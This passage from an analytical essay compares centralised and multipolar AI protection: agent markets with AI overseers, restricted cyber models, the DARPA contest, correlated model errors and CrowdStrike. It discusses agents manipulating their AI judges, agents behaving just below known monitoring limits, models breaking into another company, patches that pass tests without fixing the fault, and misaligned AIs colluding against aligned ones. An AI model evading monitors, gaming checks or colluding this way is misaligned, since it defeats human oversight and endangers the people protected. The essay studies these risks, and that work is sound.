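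An umbrella organisation would coordinate the network, set the rules for governance and safety, and possibly pool computing power and part of the funding. It would also work with a globally representative body, perhaps linked to the United Nations, that set safety standards for all countries, including undemocratic ones. Some safety methods would reach every country through this body. Bengio did not want the umbrella organisation to command the laboratories, because he regarded one strong authority over all of them as another single point of failure. Still, an organisation that supplied most of a laboratory's computing power could put heavy pressure on it without giving a formal order.

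The laboratories would also rely on national-security agencies to deploy the defences, which would make governments the operators. The laboratories' ban on seeking dominance would then protect people only if it also bound the agencies.

In December 2025, Bengio restated the problem in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, an essay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, a collection on the economics of AI. He distinguishes three dangers: weak actors who cause destructive chaos, strong actors who concentrate power, and rogue AIs that escape control. He argues that these dangers are global and that countries must manage advanced AI as a global public good. Choosing an arrangement is difficult because keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes chaos less likely but concentrates power, while spreading it widely has the opposite effects.

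A network can also leave the countries outside it dependent on its members. According to the newsletter Aventine, Bengio is among those who think middle powers, influential countries with less power than the United States or China, need their own AI strategy. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations warned in the same issue that a superpower could cut off another country's access to AI models during a dispute. If those models were also protecting the country, it would lose that protection too.

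### A market for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using a market to restrain AI systems. They were worried about a "patchwork AGI", a general intelligence that emerges from many narrower AI agents working together. For example, three agents might produce a financial report that none could write alone, with one finding a company's accounts, another extracting the figures and a third analysing them. People might not notice when such a group became able to do almost anything.

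*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes that agents trade inside a controlled environment, called a sandbox economy. It classifies such economies by whether somebody designed them and by how freely they connect with the outside world. The design by Tomašev and colleagues has four layers of defence: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation with legal liability and insurance. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent must deposit a stake, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading in response to unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions.

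This design also has an oracle problem, because somebody has to decide whether an agent did what it promised. Tomašev and colleagues would give that job to AI judges provided by independent bodies, since an agent might try to manipulate its judge. The stakes would work best on owners who care about money, and would do little to deter members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

The proposal also differs from Foresight Institute's on openness. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because they expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any known limit. That is sensible when one group watches another, but the members of a multipolar shield watch each other, and a member that did not know the conditions could not tell a lawful raid from an unlawful one.

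Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of AI agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. But the market needs a central register of identities and somebody with the power to pause trading, so the decision to stop looks rather centralised. They acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these central parts and use them as weapons.

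### Everyday coordination costs

Separate operators would get in each other's way even on ordinary days, when no member has gone rogue and no new plague has appeared. For example, a company that finds intruders in its network may not warn others because it wants to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may keep quiet to protect a source. Tomašev and colleagues suggest shared hubs where operators report incidents and weaknesses, open only to vetted people and monitoring systems. Restricting access makes sense because a warning about an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers, but somebody then has to decide who receives the warning, and those left out stay exposed.

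Operators can also respond in incompatible ways. Suppose the same intruder has entered two countries' hospital networks. One operator disconnects the infected computers at once, while the other leaves them running to find out who controls them. Either choice might be right on its own, but disconnecting the computers alerts the intruder, who then hides, so the second operator learns nothing. A central protector could pick one plan, but separate operators need to agree beforehand on who leads and which actions require a call to the others.

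Another problem is disputed attribution, or disagreement about who was responsible. In the raid on the vaccine laboratory, the fifth country might say that hackers had taken over its machines. If this is true, the country is a victim and needs help, but if it is false, the time the others spend investigating helps the raider. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related "problem of many hands", where harm results from the actions of many agents and no single one is fully responsible. They would give every agent an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner and record its decisions in a log that nobody can alter. This would help with registered agents, but an attacker could stay unregistered or steal somebody else's identity.

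Coordination gets harder as the number of operators grows. Five operators form 10 pairs that might need to talk to each other, and 50 operators form 1,225. If all 50 report to a shared clearing house instead, they need only 50 connections, but they all depend on the clearing house.

### What American police forces shared

American police forces provide some evidence on which tasks suit small, separate bodies. In the 1960s and 1970s, official commissions wanted to merge many local forces, and some proposals would have cut the number of metropolitan agencies by as much as 90%. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker pointed out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (1976) that none of the main recommendations cited empirical evidence.

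Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and her colleagues studied 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states. They drew these from 200 areas that each had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state. According to the project's archived record, *Decision-Related Research on the Organization of Service Delivery Systems in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, 1984), the data came from personal and telephone interviews, postal questionnaires, census tables and other public files.

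The researchers found 1,278 agencies that patrolled the streets, and the median one had 10 sworn officers. Only 213 agencies trained recruits, and 83 ran crime laboratories. Among the agencies that dealt directly with the public, 15% trained their own recruits, 11% ran their own pretrial detention and 8% did their own laboratory work. The rest obtained these services from state agencies, county sheriffs, regional academies or other specialists, so small forces could use expensive equipment without owning it.

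Smaller police departments also put a larger share of their officers on the street. Departments with 10 or fewer officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, compared with 56% in departments with more than 150. At 10 p.m., the median department with 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter on the street, while the median large department had about an eighth.

Ostrom and colleagues found that separate police forces duplicated very little of each other's work, contrary to what critics had expected. Forces divided the work by time, place or type of case. In some towns the local police patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police usually covered the motorways. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, and half of those that both gave and received it had no formal agreement.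 Larger agencies were less likely to take part in mutual aid.

The 1976 study did not measure whether residents were safer, and more officers on the street does not necessarily mean less crime. Other work by the group looked at service quality. *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, by Ostrom and Whitaker, compared one big-city department with two neighbourhood-sized ones serving Black residents. On the website GEO, Ostrom recalls that service in the small cities was generally as good as or better than in Chicago, even though Chicago spent far more. Her team also used a survey of 2,000 residents in 109 cities. Larger cities spent more, but higher spending was not associated with better ratings from residents. Ratings depend partly on what people expect, so they are weaker evidence than a count of crimes solved.

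Large police forces had another weakness that matters for protective systems. Ostrom (1974), in *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, described New York's police department, which controlled its officers with a 400-page rulebook. Experienced officers learned that doing little was the best way to stay out of trouble, and investigators still found corruption at every level. Ostrom thought the strict internal controls had, if anything, helped the corruption continue by hiding it from outsiders. She recommended that large and small departments serve the same area, with outside audits and an independent complaints agency.

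For AI protection, these findings support a mixture of separate and shared work. Watching a particular hospital network or laboratory is somewhat like patrol in that it benefits from local knowledge, and small operators could do much of it. Analysing an unknown pathogen or testing a new AI model takes costly equipment and rare skills, so operators would do better to share them.

Ostrom's evidence on police forces fits several operators within one country much better than it fits several great powers. Police forces did not have to fear conquest by their neighbors, and they worked under state laws. Thirty states let officers chase a suspect anywhere in the state in at least some circumstances, and courts could settle disputes between agencies. Rival countries that ran protective systems would have no such authority above them.

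Formal independence may not last either. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, report that community policing was generally ineffective and often did not last when it later spread across the United States. They blame the way federal, state and local agencies interacted, which put federal initiatives ahead of local ones, militarized the police and weakened their partnerships with residents. Separate protective systems could similarly lose their independence if one government set the priorities for all of them.

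## Who gets AI defences for software in 2026

Software security is the closest thing yet to a working example of AI protecting a society. Most companies and public bodies look after the security of their own software. In 2026 many of them came to depend on a few AI companies for their strongest security tools, and those AI companies chose who could use the tools.

### Anthropic's restricted model

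In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but attackers could also use it to break in, so Anthropic kept it off general sale. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

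According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were to join the project in June, with power, water and healthcare among the new industries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way directs help to software that many others rely on, but a hospital that wrote its own scheduling program would probably not qualify. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools.

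Glasswing resembles the mixed case of five agencies that each run a copy of the same model. About 200 organisations use Mythos Preview and none can give orders to the rest, but a flaw that the model overlooks may stay hidden from all of them. The partners make the final decisions about their own security and can use other models. However, Anthropic could withdraw Mythos Preview, and the US government can also intervene. In 2026 the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

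### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

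Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Independent security firms checked many of the results before Anthropic passed them to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, people had checked | 1,752 |
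| Of those checked, confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking, at maintainers' request. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same rates hold for the unchecked flaws, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

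That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were. The software industry normally allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and much of that time had not yet passed. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic found that people had become the bottleneck. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they could not keep up.

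Companies can move faster on code they own. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But users remain at risk until they install the new version.

### OpenAI's wider release

In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest abilities to a small number of selected organisations. OpenAI reasoned that a country's security depends on a great many defenders, including government agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure.

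OpenAI's next model made this position harder to maintain. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI calls a model critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, as "high". It tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

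OpenAI also slowed its training, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, with the largest planned run still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It expected AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

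By the start of September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical threshold. It still planned a broad release, but only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had instead restricted a whole model. OpenAI's approach helps more people, but it depends on safeguards that can tell a defender's request from an attacker's, and Anthropic had said in May that no company had strong enough safeguards.

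In late August, both companies and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

### Seven systems in one contest

Glasswing's partners all used the same model, so their results cannot show how much a society gains from having several. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, gives some idea of the gain. It asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws without human help, and seven of 42 reached the 2025 final. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Each system worked separately for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

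The seven systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). The winner, Team Atlanta, reports in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that its system found 43 and patched 31. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole final and gives totals for the other teams in its accuracy figures.

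| Team | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 |
| All seven together | 54 | 43 |

Together, the seven systems found about a quarter more flaws than the best one alone and patched over a third more. Some of the gain came from differences in method. For example, only Trail of Bits caught a flaw in a video decoder, because the usual detection tool doesn't catch that type of error.

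Some of the gain from having seven systems was protection against ordinary failures, and better engineering of one system could have provided part of that protection. Team Atlanta's system failed on every task involving one Java program, in which several other teams found flaws. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final. The team that found 41 flaws and patched only three had a bug in the software that submitted its patches. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

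All seven teams missed the same nine planted flaws. Two of these involved encryption steps that the language models kept getting wrong. Every team used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an eighth team with the same suppliers might well have missed those two flaws too.

The organisers arranged for every team's system to become open source, so anyone can copy the software. But the systems need a language model for much of their work, and only one team used an open-source model in the final. The systems' performance therefore depends heavily on companies that can choose their customers.

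Separate teams also helped to check each other's repairs, because the organisers tested each patch against every team's demonstrations of the flaw. Even good tests can miss mistakes. In a laboratory experiment, Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents repair the planted flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, though all of these had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The agents used a model from February 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

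### The cryptography dispute

Flaws in the mathematics of encryption are also slow to patch, because thousands of products may use the same method. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two findings that researchers made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

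The companies' unpublished results worried the government more. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. None of the three companies had broken the main forms of encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

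OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December after their researchers independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed for quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

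The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. She argued for careful disclosure, but said nobody could assume that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers gain confidence in a method by trying to break it, so a pause would also leave them less sure which methods to trust. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing, but she urged organisations to move faster to methods that can resist quantum computers.

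HAWK is a good example for her side, since researchers found its weakness while it was still a proposal. The world is replacing its older encryption, so this is an unusually good time to discover that a candidate is weak. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also helps her case because a third could presumably do the same. A pause might still gain time if every laboratory able to make such discoveries observed it. That is a lot to assume about laboratories in other countries, and the companies can keep dangerous details secret without stopping the research.

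The dispute also suggests that American software defence is more centralised than it looks. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the agency's handling of encryption. Several companies compete to build the defences, but if he is right, one government can stop any of them from releasing a model.

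### When to widen access

Anthropic says its restrictions are meant to give defenders a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It said it wanted to make such models generally available once its own safeguards were strong enough.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly maintainers can fix flaws. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws a week in a large program, and the program's maintainers can fix 20. After ten weeks, 800 flaws remain open. If everybody has the model, attackers can find those 800 too, so it is safer to restrict access while the maintainers catch up. If the maintainers can fix 120 a week, no backlog builds up, and broad access looks better because every other organisation can search its own code. The open-source figures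 from May look more like the first case, while the companies that patched their own code quickly were closer to the second.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a much broader case for access. He contrasts a future that relies on a single superintelligent AI, built by trustworthy people who got there first, with one in which almost everyone can use powerful AI from many sources. He accepts that the second future would have accidents and malicious uses, as with every earlier technology. But he expects it to be more resilient, because billions of people would have the means to protect themselves and no single failure would reach everyone. He thinks concentrated power helped cause some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments.

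Naam therefore puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is too dangerous for a plural world. Only extremely strong evidence would change his mind, not hypothetical cases. One reader objected that diversity is not automatically good, since a great variety of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would not make the world safer.

Although the discoveries of 2026 are real, they probably fall short of Naam's standard. They show that an AI model can find thousands of serious flaws in important software, but not that giving everyone such a model would lead to a catastrophe. A wave of severe attacks after a careless release would be much stronger evidence, but by then the harm would be done. A society could probably recover from many cyberattacks and then change its policy, so Naam's standard is more reasonable for software than for a pathogen that could kill billions after one release.

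Glasswing also falls somewhere between his two futures. It has about 200 users, and Anthropic has several strong rivals and describes the restriction as temporary. His worry about concentrated power still applies in a weaker form, because one company decides who gets access first.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes that worry further. She warns that if one company pulled far ahead, the police and the army might have to rely on its AI for protection, even against the company itself. She is interested in a rule that any model a company uses internally must also be on sale to outsiders, with a third party checking compliance. This would stop a company from keeping its best defences for itself. But the rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to anyone who could pay, including attackers, or to stop using it. An exception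 for dangerous models would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which models qualified.

### How far software resembles other threats

Defenders have unusual advantages in software. They can search their own code before they release it, and copying a finished patch to a million computers costs almost nothing. Defending against a new pathogen is much harder. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and administer it while the disease spread. A model that finds dangerous sequences may also help attackers more than defenders, because nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen in two weeks. Broad access to AI models could therefore work well for software but be a mistake in biology.

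The events of 2026 also did not test the hardest part of a multipolar arrangement. Glasswing's partners were repairing their own products, and none had to restrain a partner that had turned against the rest. The teams in DARPA's contest did not have to agree on a response or share a budget, and the organisers decided what counted as a flaw. No country handed all its software defence to one central system either, so there are no results from a central system to compare with these.

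The shortage of people to act on what AI finds is more likely to carry over to other fields. If a DNA supplier's software flagged ten times as many suspicious orders, the staff who question customers would soon have a backlog like that of open-source maintainers. The supplier could hire more staff, let the software refuse orders by itself, or ship some orders unchecked. A single national screening agency would face the same choice as 50 separate suppliers.

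## What several systems catch that one misses

An extra protective system is useful only if it catches what the others miss. The seven systems in DARPA's contest all missed the same nine flaws. If each had missed flaws at its actual rate but independently of the others, the expected number missed by all seven would have been about 0.5.

### The arithmetic of missed attacks

Suppose a protective system misses 10% of attacks. If three such systems look for the same attacks and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 attacks, one system would miss 100 and the three together would miss one.

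Now suppose that a fifth of each system's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a type of attack that was absent from everyone's training data. This shared gap covers 2% of attacks, and nobody catches those. Each system misses another 8% for reasons of its own, which is 8/98 of the attacks outside the gap. The chance that all three miss is then

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)³ ≈ 2.05%.

When a common cause accounts for a fifth of each system's misses, three systems together miss 20 times as many attacks as three independent systems would. A fourth system would lower the miss rate only to about 2.00%, and no number of further systems would take it below 2%. Reducing the common cause helps much more. If it accounted for a tenth of each system's misses, three systems would miss about 1.1% of attacks.

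The calculation treats attacks as random, but a clever attacker will search for one that the systems miss. An attacker with copies of all the systems could keep trying new variants in private until one gets through. On average, this would take 10 tries against a single system, about 50 against three that share a fifth of their misses, and 1,000 against three independent ones. The attacker eventually succeeds in every case, so operators have good reason to stop strangers from testing attacks on their systems.

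### One alarm or two

So far, an alarm from any one of the three systems has been enough for action, but that rule risks false alarms. Suppose each system also wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and that a fifth of its false alarms may likewise have a common cause.

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Attacks missed, a fifth of errors shared | False alarms, a fifth of errors shared |
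|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three may act | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% | 24% | 0.2% |

If three systems each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, a two-of-three rule fails to stop 2.8% of attacks. Exactly two systems miss 2.7% (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), and all three miss 0.1%. The rule still stops more attacks than a single system does when the three systems share a fifth of their errors.

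If a DNA supplier receives a million harmless orders and 100 dangerous ones, and the systems' errors are independent, the any-one rule will probably catch all 100 dangerous orders but also stop about 30,000 harmless ones. The two-of-three rule will stop only about 300 harmless orders but let about three dangerous ones through. If the supplier has enough staff to investigate about 30,000 held orders, it could use both rules, holding an order after one alarm and refusing it after two.

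### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried for decades to get independent errors by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

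Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those tests.

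Versions from different universities also failed together, so similar schooling doesn't explain the shared failures. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for such cases, based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that one system fails on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that a second one does. If nothing else connects them, the chance that both fail is

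average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance between two systems' misses is positive when cases hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. It can be large even if the systems have no code, data or supplier in common. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each system misses 91% of the hard attacks but only 1% of the easy ones. Each system still misses 10% of attacks overall, but three of them together miss about 7.5%, because all three usually miss the same hard ones.

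In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be smaller. Programs written with different coding tools often failed on exactly the same tests, as happened in 87 of the 158 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

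Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 tests. Two better programs could always outvote it, so much of the benefit was protection against choosing that program. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

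### Language models with the same blind spots

AI protectors may well run on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points to this rate on the first set and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs.

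The best models may miss each other's errors if they make the same ones. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI that checks another AI's work on a suspicious virus could likewise accept a wrong conclusion that it would have reached itself.

Their models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer measurements mostly agree. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) examined 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas Chen calculated an expected rate of only 2.3% from the way pairs of models erred together. Some of the 17 problems may have had wrong answer keys.

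A government that compares its protective AI systems only in pairs can't tell how often all of them will miss the same attack. Suppose three systems each miss 10 attacks in 100, and every pair has two misses in common. If those two are the same for every pair, no system catches them, but if they are different for each pair, every attack is caught by at least one system.

Averaging numerical estimates, such as forecasts of how far an outbreak will spread, has a similar limit. If the errors of *n* equally good estimates correlate at *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

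*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that made rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and a million would be worth less than 1.7. For larger models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies.

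The benefit of choosing models from different families is less clear. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, but the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters. The small models that made numerical estimates showed no clear difference between families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another family shared just as many errors. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a decisive one worked better, though the experiment compared only six set-ups.

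A majority vote can also do worse than the best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best was right 90.5% of the time, while a majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure by itself is little evidence of what the group knew, because 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. When only one system raises a correct alarm, somebody has to be able to check it for it to be useful.

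Using different kinds of checks is probably a more reliable way to get independence. Ghanem recommends combining language models with rule-based tools and mathematical proofs, which won't share a model's blind spots for the types of flaw they cover. A program that compares a DNA order with a database and an investigator who phones the customer are more likely to make different mistakes than two language models that both read the order.

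Diversity may matter most against threats that nobody has seen before. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that varied groups of AIs search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on acid for decades while a few kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right. Their subject is scientific discovery, and a society under attack can't wait decades for dissenters to be proved right. Still, an operator that keeps looking for a kind of threat that few others take seriously could be very valuable.

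Testing can't show whether systems are independent enough to prevent the rarest disasters. Butler and Finelli made this point about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that three systems jointly miss fewer than one attack in a million, testers would need about three million realistic attacks without a joint miss, and nobody has that many examples of engineered pandemics.

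### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike set off a common-cause failure by sending new detection rules to the Windows computers it protects. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position. When a new rule required the software to check the 21st piece, the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking rules before release missed the error because it was also designed for 21 pieces.

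The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care, as the US Government Accountability Office noted in *Cyber Resiliency* (2024).

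An error in ordinary rules caused the CrowdStrike outage, not an attacker or the company's AI models. The airlines and hospitals ran their computers independently, but they had all let one supplier change software deep inside their machines. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. A hospital that used a mix of Windows and these other systems would have lost only part of its network.

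CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and lets customers choose when to receive them. If the first stage had contained 1% of the machines, the same mistake might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A central protective system could also release updates in stages, which would give it some of the safety of having several systems. However, in a fast attack, the last computers to be updated would wait longest for protection.

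### If one AI in ten is aligned

Common causes also affect the risk that the protecting AIs are themselves misaligned. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one superintelligent AI or with many. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and those could protect people's interests or join coalitions that do.

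Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that having many AI systems is safer than having one. They accept that this could be wrong if the systems fight long wars, because people might die as bystanders even if some of the systems were on their side.

The thought experiment assumes that each AI's chance is independent of the others'. But the AIs could all turn out well or badly together, as Bostrom warned about OpenAI's original plan. The table shows the results for 50 AIs. In the middle row, there is an even chance that one shared method decides the outcome for all 50, and otherwise each has an independent 10% chance.

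| How the chances are connected | No AI is aligned | At least one is aligned | Most are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.5% | 99.5% | Almost 0% |
| Even chance of a shared outcome | 45% | 55% | 5% |
| Always the same outcome | 90% | 10% | 10% |

If all 50 AIs turn out the same, either all aligned or all misaligned, having many carries the same risk as having one. If each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', some will almost certainly be aligned, but a majority is very unlikely. So the argument for having many works only if a small minority of aligned AIs can protect people from the rest. If protection takes a majority, independence makes things worse than if all 50 turned out the same, because there will almost certainly be too few aligned AIs.

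Five aligned AIs out of 50 might be enough to protect society if defending is easy, or if misaligned AIs often need allies and are willing to bargain. They would not be enough if the other 45 could agree to ignore them. Either way, raising each AI's chance of being aligned above 10% would help far more than adding AIs. If each of the 50 had an independent 60% chance, the aligned ones would probably be in the majority.

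### Who does the work

Several operators will provide good protection only if they all make an effort. The economist Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that what a group gets from a shared good may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the "weakest link") or on the largest (the "best shot"). In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied these cases to the reliability of systems and called the first "total effort".

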